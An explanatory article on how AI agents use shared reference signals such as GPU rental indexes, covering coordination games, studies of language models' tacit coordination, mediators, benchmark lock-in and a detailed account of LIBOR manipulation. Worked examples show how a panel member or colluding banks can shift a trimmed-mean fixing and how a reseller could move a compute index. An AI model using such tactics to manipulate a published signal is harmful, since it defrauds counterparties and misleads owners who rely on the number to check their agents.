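# Shared reference signals for coordinating AI agents, and how they are manipulated

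## What is a shared reference signal, and why would AI agents use one?

A shared reference signal is a published number or verdict that many independent agents use to decide what to do, settle contracts or predict one another's actions. Examples include a share's closing price, a seller's star rating on an online marketplace and a language model's score on a public test. People and firms have long relied on such signals. AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as placing an order or setting a price, now use them too, sometimes without a person approving each step.

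Most of the theory of shared reference signals comes from finance, where a benchmark is a price or interest rate computed by a fixed method from submitted or observed data. AI researchers also use "benchmark" for tests of models, but calling those tests "evaluations" avoids confusion.

### From inputs to use

Take two purchasing agents. One buys computing time for a biology lab, which will need 10,000 hours in July on Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that AI developers rent by the hour. The other buys capacity in bulk for a reseller. Rents for these chips move a lot: the average H100 price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from a firm that tracks the GPU market, fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. The lab wants certainty, so in June the two agents agree on $2.80. The lab will rent its hours wherever it likes,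 and at the end of July both agents will look up a published hourly price. If that price is $3.00, the reseller pays the lab 20 cents for each hour, $2,000 in all. If it is $2.60, the lab pays the reseller $2,000. The lab receives

Q × (S − F),

where Q is the number of hours, S the published price and F the price the agents fixed in June. A negative result means that the lab pays.

S goes from raw inputs to use by the two agents in four steps. First, someone collects the inputs, which can be reports, trades, ratings or test results, depending on the signal. An aggregation rule, such as a mean or a median, then turns the inputs into one value. The value is then published, and finally the agents use it. Whoever defines, computes and publishes the signal is its administrator.

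*CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) describes a method for calculating a real price like S, the hourly price of renting an H100. CF Benchmarks, a London company, wrote it in July 2026 as a draft for internal discussion. The company's oversight body has not approved it, so the details may change. The method uses the on-demand rental prices that 15 providers post, which are offers and not necessarily completed rentals. The panel does not include the largest cloud companies. The method converts every quote to dollars per GPU per hour, then removes duplicates and quotes more than 24 hours old. It then excludes any provider whose average quote has jumped by more than 33% since its last accepted value or lies more than 60% from the panel's median. The index is the mean of the remaining quotes, with each provider's weight capped at a quarter of the total. If fewer than five providers remain,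 the index keeps its previous value. CF Benchmarks would publish the index every hour of the year for use as a reference rate and perhaps later in tradable contracts.

The administrator of a price index chooses much of how it is calculated. SemiAnalysis publishes an hourly weighted mean price for the H100 that includes the largest cloud companies, gives them more weight than their smaller rivals, and blends in surveys of contract prices. Two honest administrators can therefore publish different prices for the same chip in the same hour, and an agent that looks up "the" price of computing time is relying on one administrator's judgment of what to count.

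A party's stake in a signal is the amount it gains or loses when the signal moves by one unit. In the lab's contract, the stake is Q, the number of hours. If Q is 10,000, the lab gains $100 for each cent the published price rises, and the reseller gains $100 for each cent it falls. Manipulation means changing the inputs, or how they appear to a reader, so that the signal or an agent's reading of it moves in one's favour.

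Suppose the reseller also rents out its own chips and has the maximum 25% weight on the CF Benchmarks panel. Every provider is quoting $2.80. In the hour that settles the contract, the reseller cuts its quotes by 30%, which passes both screens and lowers the index by 7.5%, or 21 cents. It gains $2,100 on the contract, but it loses money on customers who rent at the lower price during that hour, and somebody may notice. The manipulation may not be worth it for one contract. But because the contract settles in cash, the reseller could hold a hundred of them without having chips to back them. Its gain would then be a hundred times larger, while the false quotes would cost it the same amount.

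### What a published number saves

One reason the two agents might want a published price despite that risk is that a fair price is hard to find without one. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, described a market in which two companies could pay very different rates for identical capacity and neither would know. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, gave a similar preliminary understanding in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), writing that prices form mainly in opaque deals between two parties and can vary dramatically by provider, region and type of contract.

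A benchmark helps a buyer even if the buyer never uses it to settle anything. In the World Economic Forum's *Why we need transparent financial benchmarks*, the economists Darrell Duffie, Piotr Dworczak and Haoxiang Zhu imagine a firm that urgently needs to borrow $100 million for six months. One bank offers 3.7% and another 3.8%. The firm's finance chief cannot tell how much profit either quote contains, and accepts 3.7% because calling more banks would take more time. Now suppose the firm can see LIBOR, a published average of large banks' borrowing costs, which stands at 3.25%. The first bank knows the firm can compare its quote with LIBOR, so it offers 3.5%. The firm accepts and saves about $100,000 in interest. The economists made up these numbers, so the example doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice, but it shows how a published rate can lead a bank to make a better offer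 even to a customer who calls nobody else.

Dealers often set up benchmarks themselves because the extra business can more than make up for the narrower margins. So a benchmark's administrator may well have an interest in the market it measures.

Settling a contract is a separate problem. *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) gives the example of a forward contract for gold, under which the buyer pays the difference between a price fixed today and the market price on a later date. On that date, the two sides have opposite interests in what counts as the market price. Without an independent benchmark, they may argue over the price, or deliver actual gold instead, which costs more but is harder to manipulate. They may also foresee the dispute and never sign. The lab and the reseller would face the same problem, but delivery would be less likely to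 solve it. The CFTC expects most contracts on computing power to settle in cash at first, because delivering the capacity itself poses infrastructure problems.

Duffie and Stein's example of a currency broker applies most directly to AI agents. An investor asks the broker to sell euros for dollars, and the broker reports an excellent price of $1.3500. The investor can't tell whether the price is excellent unless somebody published an exchange rate at nearly the same moment. If that rate was $1.3501, the broker's claim holds up. Duffie and Stein argue that people who know little about a market are more willing to enter it through a delegate when they can make this check. Somebody who lets an AI agent do the buying is in the same position as the investor. The agent may have bargained badly, fallen for a supplier's sales pitch, or misread its instructions. Whatever the cause, the owner can detect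 a bad purchase by comparing what the agent paid with the published price for that hour, without understanding how the agent reasons. The check is only as reliable as the published price, and it fails if the agent or its supplier can move that price.

AI agents probably need a benchmark less than people do when searching for prices, because a program can ask a hundred suppliers for a quote in the time a finance chief spends on one phone call. The difference is smaller in markets where the real prices sit in private contracts, which no number of queries will reveal. Faster search doesn't help two agents agree on a settlement when their interests are opposed. It also doesn't reassure an owner who doubts the price an agent reports, since the owner has no better reason to believe the agent's account of how hard it searched.

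### Prices, reputation scores and evaluation results

The lab's agent can use reputation scores to judge whether a provider keeps its machines running, and evaluation results to judge whether a model is good enough for the lab's work. It cannot learn either from a price. These reference signals differ from prices, and from each other, in who supplies the inputs and in whether anyone can check afterwards if the signal was right.

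A price is computed from the deals that traders and sellers make or the quotes they post. An auditor with records of completed deals can recompute the price. Posted offers and estimates are weaker evidence, since there may have been no trades at those prices. Prices are easier to check in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on a future event. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), each contract pays 0 or 1 depending on the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the payout shows how far off the price was.

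A reputation score is based on reports from parties who have dealt with the seller, or who say they have. Some of these reports can be checked against a log, such as whether the chips were available during the promised hours. Much of the rest is private experience, for which an outsider has only the rater's word. Even if every report is honest, the score describes only past dealings, and the seller may behave differently in the next one.

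Whoever runs an evaluation supplies its inputs, and that may be the developer of the model being tested. Anyone with the same model and questions can rerun the test, so the score is fairly easy to check. Whether the score predicts performance outside the test becomes clear only in use, if at all. Administrators aggregate evaluations too. The company Artificial Analysis combines ten sets of tests, covering reasoning, mathematics, coding and other tasks, into a single Intelligence Index. Galanis uses that index to measure the capability of the models in a study of trading, but notes that it does not specifically test whether a model can reason about what other traders know.

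### Agents already in the market

The clearest evidence of agents at work comes from trading. In May 2026 Robinhood, a US brokerage whose customers trade through an app, began letting them connect their own AI agents to their accounts to make trades and credit card purchases. By the end of September, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents to trade in, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. The daily figure covers more than trades, since the tools include dozens of sources of market data, and an agent may look up many prices before it buys anything, or buy nothing.

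On 29 September Robinhood announced trading agents built into its app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access, but the company said the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. A customer chooses a model, puts money in a separate account and gives instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock. A planned feature called Loops will repeat an instruction, so that an agent can check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. By default, customers must approve each trade, but they can switch this off. The published totals therefore give little indication of how many agents trade unsupervised. Roberts also names eToro, Public and Coinbase as firms that let users connect their own agents.

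The lab's contract is not yet available. CME Group, the US futures exchange operator, planned to open trading on 5 October in two contracts, each for a month's rent of a single GPU and settled in cash against indexes from the New York firm Silicon Data. In September, Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that approval would not come in time. On 18 November, Srinivasan's (2026) *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* still listed Nodal and Architect among the exchanges seeking approval. US law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and the CFTC has said that dominant firms may have enough power over prices in this market to make it manipulable. Price indexes for compute already exist, and SemiAnalysis publishes its own every hour.

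### When two agents must pick the same signal

Suppose the lab's agent and the reseller's agent have to write the same index into their contract, and there are two to choose from. Most traders already use Index X, but Index Y is harder to manipulate. If the agents propose different indexes, they sign nothing and gain nothing. A contract on X is worth 2 to each of them, and a contract on Y is worth 3 because they are less worried about manipulation. Each cell of the table lists the lab's gain first.

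| | Reseller's agent proposes X | Reseller's agent proposes Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab's agent proposes X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lab's agent proposes Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which players gain by matching their choices and more than one match is possible. Their main tool for analysing it is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both agents proposing Y is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to X alone would get 0 instead of 3. Both proposing X is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to Y alone would get 0 instead of 2, even though the pair would do better if they switched together. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by switching to the index the other proposed.

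The game has one more equilibrium, in which each agent randomly proposes X with probability 3/5 and Y with probability 2/5. Against an agent choosing this way, proposing X earns an expected 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and proposing Y earns 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, so neither agent can do better by changing its odds. The agents fail to match 48% of the time and earn 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 each would earn if both always chose X, the worse index.

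Duffie and Stein describe how a whole market can get stuck on one interest-rate benchmark. Traders prefer the benchmark that everyone else trades on because buying and selling is easiest there. As a result, "no individual actor may be willing to switch", even when moving together would make the market less open to manipulation. Duffie and Stein suggest that policymakers may have to guide traders to a new benchmark.

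When no policymaker guides two agents, the payoffs alone do not determine which index they will end up with. Something else has to decide it, perhaps a default setting that both agents' software shares, or a focal point, which is a choice that people who cannot communicate expect one another to make because it stands out.

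## How do agents settle on the same signal without agreeing to?

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked a group of people, mostly from New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York City if the two had no way to arrange it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When they had to call heads or tails and could win only by matching a partner, 36 of 42 called heads.

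The payoffs can't explain these choices, since meeting at the public library at 11:40 would have been just as good if both people had chosen it. Each person looked for an answer that the other would also expect, which depends on what the two have in common. People who take the train from New Haven arrive at Grand Central, and people from elsewhere might have named another place. Some blockchain voting schemes rely on the same idea. They pay voters who agree with the majority, in the hope that the truth is the focal point.

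Schelling thought focal points would work even when the players disagree about which match is best. Suppose the reseller's agent prefers Index X because the reseller supplies some of that index's inputs, while the lab's agent prefers Index Y. If each would rather sign on the other's favourite than not sign at all, then in Schelling's words "the need for agreement overrules the potential disagreement", and both should take whichever index stands out. Experiments support focal points mainly where the players have no such disagreement. In 2008 Vincent Crawford and colleagues reported that in some games with two options, a payoff difference of two percent made pairs match less often than random choice would have. Players fail to match if both insist on their own favourite or both give way.

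### How often do people match?

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared people who simply answered questions with people who earned money for giving the same answer as a stranger. The second group matched far more often. When asked to name a year, for example, most of them wrote the current one, while the first group's answers were scattered across many years.

Researchers measure this with the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer:

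C = Σ m(m − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of people, m is the number who chose a particular option, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose ten purchasing agents each name one of five price indexes. Six name the first, three name another, and one names a third. Then C = (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 36/90 = 0.4, so two agents drawn at random would be able to sign a contract 40% of the time.

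If the agents had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 20%. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers often multiply C by the number of options, which here gives a normalised score of 5 × 0.4 = 2. Random choice gives a score of 1 on average, and the maximum with five options is 5.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, gave participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham lists of options under three different instructions, which were to pick an option, to guess what a randomly paired participant would choose, and to choose as if trying to match that participant. The average normalised scores for picking, guessing and coordinating were 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85 in Amsterdam, and 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18 in Nottingham. People's own tastes therefore produced hardly any agreement, and they matched much more often when they tried to.

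### Level-k reasoning and team reasoning

The two main explanations of how people do this are level-k reasoning and team reasoning. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player chooses on impulse or at random, and a player at each higher level chooses the best reply to the level below. On this view, people match because they share beliefs about which option others would be drawn to before thinking. Cognitive hierarchy theory, which Bardsley and colleagues tested, is closely related. In team reasoning, a player instead asks "what should we do?", finds the rule that would work best if both players followed it, and does their part.

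Level-k reasoning and team reasoning can lead to different choices. Suppose two agents have to match on one of three indexes. If they match, a contract on either of the first two is worth 10 to each agent, and a contract on the third is worth 9. The first two are so alike that neither agent can tell which one the other will choose. A level-1 agent, which expects its partner to choose at random, expects 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 from either of the first two and 9 × 1/3 = 3 from the third, so it chooses one of the first two. Higher-level agents expect this and do the same. But the agents pick the same index only half the time, so they each earn 5 on average. Agents that reason as a team notice that they can earn 9 each every time by choosing the index that differs from the other two.

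Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in their Amsterdam experiment and for cognitive hierarchy theory in their Nottingham experiment. If people coordinate by predicting what others are drawn to, instructions to guess and instructions to coordinate should produce similar results. That is roughly what happened in Nottingham, but in Amsterdam people matched much more often when coordinating than when guessing.

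Later experiments haven't established a single explanation either. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) used games designed to separate team reasoning from a simple strategy of choosing the best reply to a partner who picks at random. The results did not fit the simple strategy. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) used games with two interchangeable options and a third that was always best for the team. People were more likely to reason as a team when the third option split the payoffs more equally than the others, and less likely when the interchangeable options paid both players more, as the twins do in the example above. So a slightly higher payoff can draw even people away from the option on which they would reliably meet.

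### Language models on the same questions

In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment posted online, five leading reasoning models of 2025 from five companies answered 75 short prompts such as "a capital in Europe". Each model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. All five answered 7 to "a number between 1 and 10", and four named Springfield as a minor town in the USA. The models earned 644 of 1,500 possible points, so two models matched on 43% of prompts on average. That is quite high for open questions, but lower than the experimenter had expected.

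Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models the 14 questions from Amsterdam and the 14 from Nottingham, with the same three instructions, and compared the answers with those of the human participants. They ran each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The main analysis covers seven models whose trained parameters are public: three from Meta's Llama family, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-oss family.

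Pooled together, the seven models matched more often than people under "pick", and the gap narrowed under "guess" and "coordinate". The models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. The table gives the normalised scores for two families separately. The last row for each city adds a "culture" prompt, explained below.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
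|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate with culture prompt | – | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, coordinate with culture prompt | – | 2.66 | 2.31 |

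Models did better within one family than in the mixed pool, and on the Nottingham questions the Llama models outperformed people. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the answers. That is unsurprising, since models from one developer share much of their training and probably have similar default answers. A market where most agents run on one model family would therefore settle on a signal more easily than a mixed one.

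The three Nottingham questions with the largest gaps show where the models went wrong. The options on one were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida and the models tended to choose whichever place came first. On a list of prizes, people chose money and the models often chose chocolate. On a fourth question, which listed the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list, which would make it a good focal point if everybody looked for primes.

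Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. The larger model's logs often contained long arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option, which fails when two agents see the same options in different orders. A long argument can also turn up too many reasons to choose something. Given a prompt about Nottingham at high reasoning effort, the larger model often chose 1978 because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year. That is reasonable, but fewer people will think of it than will notice that 2000 stands out.

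Changing the prompt did help. With the "culture" prompt, Aharon and colleagues told each model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same city, and that it should choose what they would both like as people from there. Both families then beat the human scores in both cities. On the question about times of the week, the models chose Saturday night almost every time, and the normalised score rose to 4.74 out of 5. The culture prompt did not help with Florida. A prompt that recommended choosing the option most different from the others worked better there. The models then matched one another about as often as people had, but on a different answer, Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States.

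Agents that coordinate well among themselves can make coordination harder for the people who share a market with them. Aharon and colleagues combined 50 human answers with 50 answers from the larger GPT-oss model and compared the mixed group's score with the score of people alone. On the coordinate questions, adding the model lowered the score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the losses fell to 0.09 and 0.49.

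Choosing an index differs from these questions because the parties often want different things. Aharon and colleagues also tested a board game in which two players each assign every disk to one of them. A player earns a disk's value only if both assign it to that player, and both lose a fifth of its value if they disagree. Pairs of people earned about 51 points in total across the games. When GPT-oss-120B played against recorded human choices, the two sides together earned about 61. A program that gave each disk to the nearer player did better still, with 66 or 76 points depending on which side it played. Distance was a focal point because both sides could see it on the board, and the programs that followed it gave up some disks to avoid disagreements over others. Nobody has run a comparable test with models choosing between real price indexes.

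### Shared bias or reasoning about others?

A reader of *Can LLMs Coordinate?* objected that the models' matching answers looked like "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". Models that learned from similar text may give the same answers without considering one another. The experimenter replied that the reasoning text of one model, Claude, showed it looking for a "Schelling point", a term not in the prompt. But the experimenter agreed that the test lacked a baseline, in which models answer the same prompts without knowing they should match.

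The "pick" instruction used by Aharon and colleagues is such a baseline, and the results mostly favour the objection. When people go from picking to coordinating, their scores rise by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while the scores of the Llama and Qwen models rise by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the agreement among these models was already there when they had no reason to agree. The reasoning text is weaker evidence than it looks, because the GPT-oss models also wrote at length about the task before choosing the first option. However, the culture prompt shows that models can adjust their answer to a described partner, even if they don't do this well unprompted. The main tests also used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reason about their partners better.

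Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models with a different method in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* They had copies of the same model play one-shot games without communicating, and told each copy only that the other players were running the same model. They rotated the labels of the options so that a habit of choosing the first one would not look like coordination. On their scale, 0 is the game-theoretic baseline for uncoordinated play, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of seven types of two-player game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Scores for the eleven smaller models, all with published parameters, varied widely.

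Many of the smaller models did well in games that reward matching but badly in games that reward choosing differently, where several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that two copies with the same information tend to reason to the same action and have no external signal to assign them different roles. Coordination also weakened as the groups grew. In games between two teams of two or three agents with three options each, nearly all the smaller models scored below the baseline in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the two stronger models on these games because of the cost. A market has far more than six agents, so shared habits alone seem unlikely to coordinate one.

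Whether two agents match by habit or by reasoning makes little difference if they only need to write the same index into a contract, but it matters more for security. If agents tend to choose the first index on a list, whoever orders the list has a good deal of influence over which index they use, without changing any index's inputs.

### An outside device can choose the outcome

An outside signal can also give agents different roles. The game theorist Robert Aumann worked out how in 1974 with the correlated equilibrium, which Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) describe in *Position*, a paper on mediating between AI agents. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everybody knows, and privately recommends to each player its own action. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs.

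Suppose two labs share a cluster of GPUs, and each lab's agent can either hold back or flood the queue with jobs. If both hold back, each earns 6. If only one floods the queue, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both flood it, the cluster crashes and neither earns anything.

| | Agent B holds back | Agent B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent A floods** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

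The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent floods the queue and the other holds back. In the third, each agent holds back with probability 2/3. Holding back then earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 on average, or about 4.67, and flooding earns the same, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3. Both agents flood in one round out of nine on average, which crashes the cluster.

Now suppose a device draws one of three cards with equal probability: both hold back, only A floods, or only B floods. Each agent sees only its own action. An agent told to flood knows that the other will hold back, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent told to hold back knows that the other is equally likely to hold back or flood, so it earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying. Both agents therefore obey, and each earns (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average. This is more than 14/3 because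 the device never has both agents flood, which would crash the cluster.

The recommendations need to be private. If both agents could see the card that has them both hold back, each would know the other was going to hold back and would flood the queue to earn 7. A public announcement can only lead the agents to one of the ordinary Nash equilibria, and no mixture of those gives both agents more than 14/3. Most reference signals are public, so they have this limit too. The limit doesn't matter when the agents only need to match, as with the two indexes, because both matches are already Nash equilibria and the announcement only has to select one.

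The device's operator has a lot of freedom in choosing what the agents will do. If it draws the card telling both to hold back with probability 1/2 and each of the other two cards with probability 1/4, each agent earns 5.25 on average, the most that any device treating them equally can achieve. The operator could instead tell A to flood and B to hold back every time, so that A earns 7 and B earns 2. B would still obey, because it would earn 0 by flooding, and A could not do better by disobeying either. Compared with drawing the three cards with equal probability, A gains 2 a round and B loses 3, so A would have reason to pay the operator for the change.

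Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should use this power to promote social welfare. In their example, two companies' negotiating agents must use the same format, either free-form language or structured messages. The companies earn 5 and 3 if both use free-form language, 3 and 5 if both use structured messages, and lose 2 each if the formats differ. Without a mediator, the equilibrium in which both choose at random gives each less than 1 on average. A mediator that recommends each format half the time gives each an average of 4. It could also always recommend structured messages, and the company that prefers free-form language would still comply, since it would earn 3 by complying and lose 2 by switching.

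Whoever controls a published signal, a default setting or a regulator's recommendation that agents use to select an outcome can also favour one side without falsifying any inputs, as long as no agent would abandon the selected outcome on its own. Sellers can use a public number to settle on a high price without talking to one another.

### Why one signal crowds out the rest

Focal points and recommendations explain how two agents arrive at the same signal. A whole market also tends to move towards one signal over time, and Duffie and Stein identify two forces behind this.

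One reason traders settle on the same benchmark is the information it gives them. They give up trades that would have suited them better so they can compare offers and check on their brokers. In Duffie and Stein's example, a trader who would ideally trade currency at 5 pm in London may do it at 4 pm instead, because that is when the WM/Reuters exchange-rate benchmark is set.

The other is liquidity, or how easily a trader can buy or sell without delay or a worse price. When many people trade contracts tied to the same benchmark, the gap between buying and selling prices narrows and large trades move the price less. This attracts more traders, which improves liquidity further. Exchanges and dealers then have a reason to create more futures, options and other products based on the benchmark, and these make the original contracts more useful to hold.

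A group of London banks introduced LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, in 1969 to attract international borrowers. It included the extra interest that lenders charge for the risk of a bank failing, which suited banks that wanted to protect themselves against changes in their own borrowing costs. Most traders of interest-rate derivatives had no use for that component, but they used LIBOR anyway because most trading already used it. Duffie and Stein cite a 2014 report in which 65% of the $107 trillion in dollar interest-rate swaps depended on LIBOR, as did 97% of the $3.4 trillion in syndicated loans, which several lenders make together.

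The game between the lab and the reseller can show why such a market stays where it is. Suppose that many agents meet in random pairs and sign a contract only if both use the same index. As before, a contract on X is worth 2 to each agent and a contract on Y is worth 3. If a share s of the market uses Y, then using Y earns 3s on average and using X earns 2(1 − s). Switching from X to Y pays only when

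3s > 2(1 − s), or s > 2/5.

So more than 40% of the market has to use Y before any agent would want to join. The required share is lower if Y is much better than X. For example, 20% would be enough if a contract on Y were worth 8. Real markets are less strict because a trader can use more than one benchmark at a time, and an early user of Y may find a partner who also wants it. But a trader who leaves the dominant benchmark still faces thinner trading immediately and benefits only if enough others follow.

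AI agents could make this problem worse or better. Agents from one model family are likely to have the same default index, and if their training text mostly mentions the index that already dominates, they will probably favour it. But a developer or platform that changes the default for all its agents could move 40% of a market to another index in one afternoon, which no single LIBOR trader could do. It would then be in the position of the operator with the cards, and other market users would have to hope that it chose the better index.

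Concentration also makes manipulation more profitable, because a trader can build a very large position in contracts tied to the dominant benchmark without moving their price much. Duffie and Stein point out that even a shift of one hundredth of a percentage point in the benchmark can then bring a significant profit.

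## How was LIBOR manipulated?

For years, traders at several banks tried to shift LIBOR by one or two basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). During the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks also understated their borrowing costs to look healthier. The case is unusually well documented because investigators recovered many of the messages in which employees arranged the manipulation, and researchers have every bank's daily submissions.

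### The question and the calculation

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body that no regulator supervised, administered LIBOR. For each currency, it chose a panel of large banks and asked each one the interest rate at which it could borrow from other banks, without collateral, if it sought and accepted offers for a reasonable sum just before 11 a.m. in London. The question was hypothetical, so a bank had to answer even on a day when it borrowed nothing. The panels covered ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths, from overnight to twelve months, for a total of 150 rates a day.

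The dollar panel had sixteen banks until early 2011. Each morning Thomson Reuters, the BBA's agent, dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. It published the average, known as the fixing, along with every bank's submission.

The BBA estimated that swaps with a notional value of about $350 trillion and loans of $10 trillion depended on LIBOR, according to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012) on the British bank Barclays. In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays a floating rate, usually three-month LIBOR. The two sides don't exchange the notional sum, so $350 trillion greatly overstates the money at risk. But a change of one basis point that lasted a year would still shift about $35 billion between the two sides of those swaps.

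Dropping the extremes limits the damage from one absurd submission, but a single bank can still move the fixing. Suppose eight banks submit rates from 5.30% to 5.44%, spaced 0.02 percentage points apart. The calculation drops the top two and the bottom two, and the other four average 5.37%. If the bank that submitted 5.40% owes three months' interest at LIBOR on $100 billion, it would like a lower rate. The table shows what it gains by changing its submission while the other seven banks keep theirs.

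| The bank submits | Submissions that count | Fixing | Bank's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.40 (its honest estimate) | 5.34, 5.36, 5.38, 5.40 | 5.37 | – |
| 5.38 | 5.34, 5.36, 5.38, 5.38 | 5.365 | $1.25 million |
| 5.32 | 5.32, 5.34, 5.36, 5.38 | 5.35 | $5 million |
| 5.20 | 5.32, 5.34, 5.36, 5.38 | 5.35 | $5 million |

If the bank submits 5.20 instead of 5.40, the calculation discards the 5.20, but the fixing still falls by two basis points because another bank's 5.32 replaces the 5.40 in the average. That fall is worth $100 billion × 0.0002 × ¼ = $5 million. Traders at Barclays understood this. In November 2005, a senior trader in New York wrote, "WE HAVE TO GET KICKED OUT OF THE FIXINGS TOMORROW!!" The bank gains nothing more by submitting a rate below 5.32, which later helped researchers detect manipulation.

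Banks that act together can move the fixing further than one bank can. If the bank at 5.38 also submits 5.20, the fixing falls to 5.33. If the bank at 5.36 joins them, the calculation can no longer discard every false submission, and the fixing drops to 5.29. The three banks could then push it as low as they liked. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) points out that this would have taken five banks on the real dollar panel.

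### Traders who asked for a rate

From mid-2005 until the autumn of 2007, and occasionally into 2009, swaps traders at Barclays asked the colleagues who set the bank's LIBOR submissions to raise or lower them. The submitters regularly did so, by one basis point or more. "Done ... for you big boy", one replied to a request in April 2006. That September, a trader told a submitter about "a big position in 3m libor for the next 3 days" and asked for a fixing of 5.39. The traders did not try to hide the requests from their supervisors. Those who traded euro swaps would shout across the desk to check that no colleague needed the rate to move in the opposite direction.

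Some of the participants knew they were doing something wrong. In an exchange from March 2006 that Youle quotes, a submitter told a trader that he was "going 90" although he should have been posting 91. The trader promised to put his name in golden letters in a book about the business, and the submitter replied that he would rather not be in any book. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, checked about 100 requests and found that the submissions were consistent with the requests about 70% of the time. Some of those submissions would probably have been the same without a request, so the requests likely influenced fewer than 70% of them.

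Barclays traders did the same with Euribor, the equivalent rate for euros, working with traders at other banks. More than 40 banks sat on the Euribor panel, and the calculation dropped the top and bottom 15% of submissions, so a single bank had little influence. Over four months, a senior Barclays trader persuaded traders at other banks to ask for low three-month submissions on 19 March 2007, when futures contracts settled. He told one of them that he would hold 80,000 contracts. Each contract covers three months' interest on €1 million, so one basis point was worth €25 a contract, or €2 million in all. The next day he said he believed he had influenced five other banks.

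He may have been boasting. The CFTC found that Barclays had attempted to manipulate the rates and had made false reports, neither of which required proof that any fixing moved. Barclays settled without admitting or denying the findings, except where it had admitted them to other authorities. The messages are strong evidence that the traders tried to manipulate LIBOR and that the submitters helped them, but much weaker evidence of how far LIBOR was from the correct rate.

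### Banks that wanted to look healthy

The second motive, to avoid looking financially weak, appeared in August 2007, when banks became reluctant to lend to one another for more than about a month. Because the BBA published each bank's submission, a bank that reported a high borrowing cost looked like it was in trouble. On 3 September, Barclays made the highest dollar submissions on the panel for at least three loan lengths, six to nine basis points above the fixing. That day Bloomberg ran a column about the bank's "Money-Market Beating" and asked what was wrong there.

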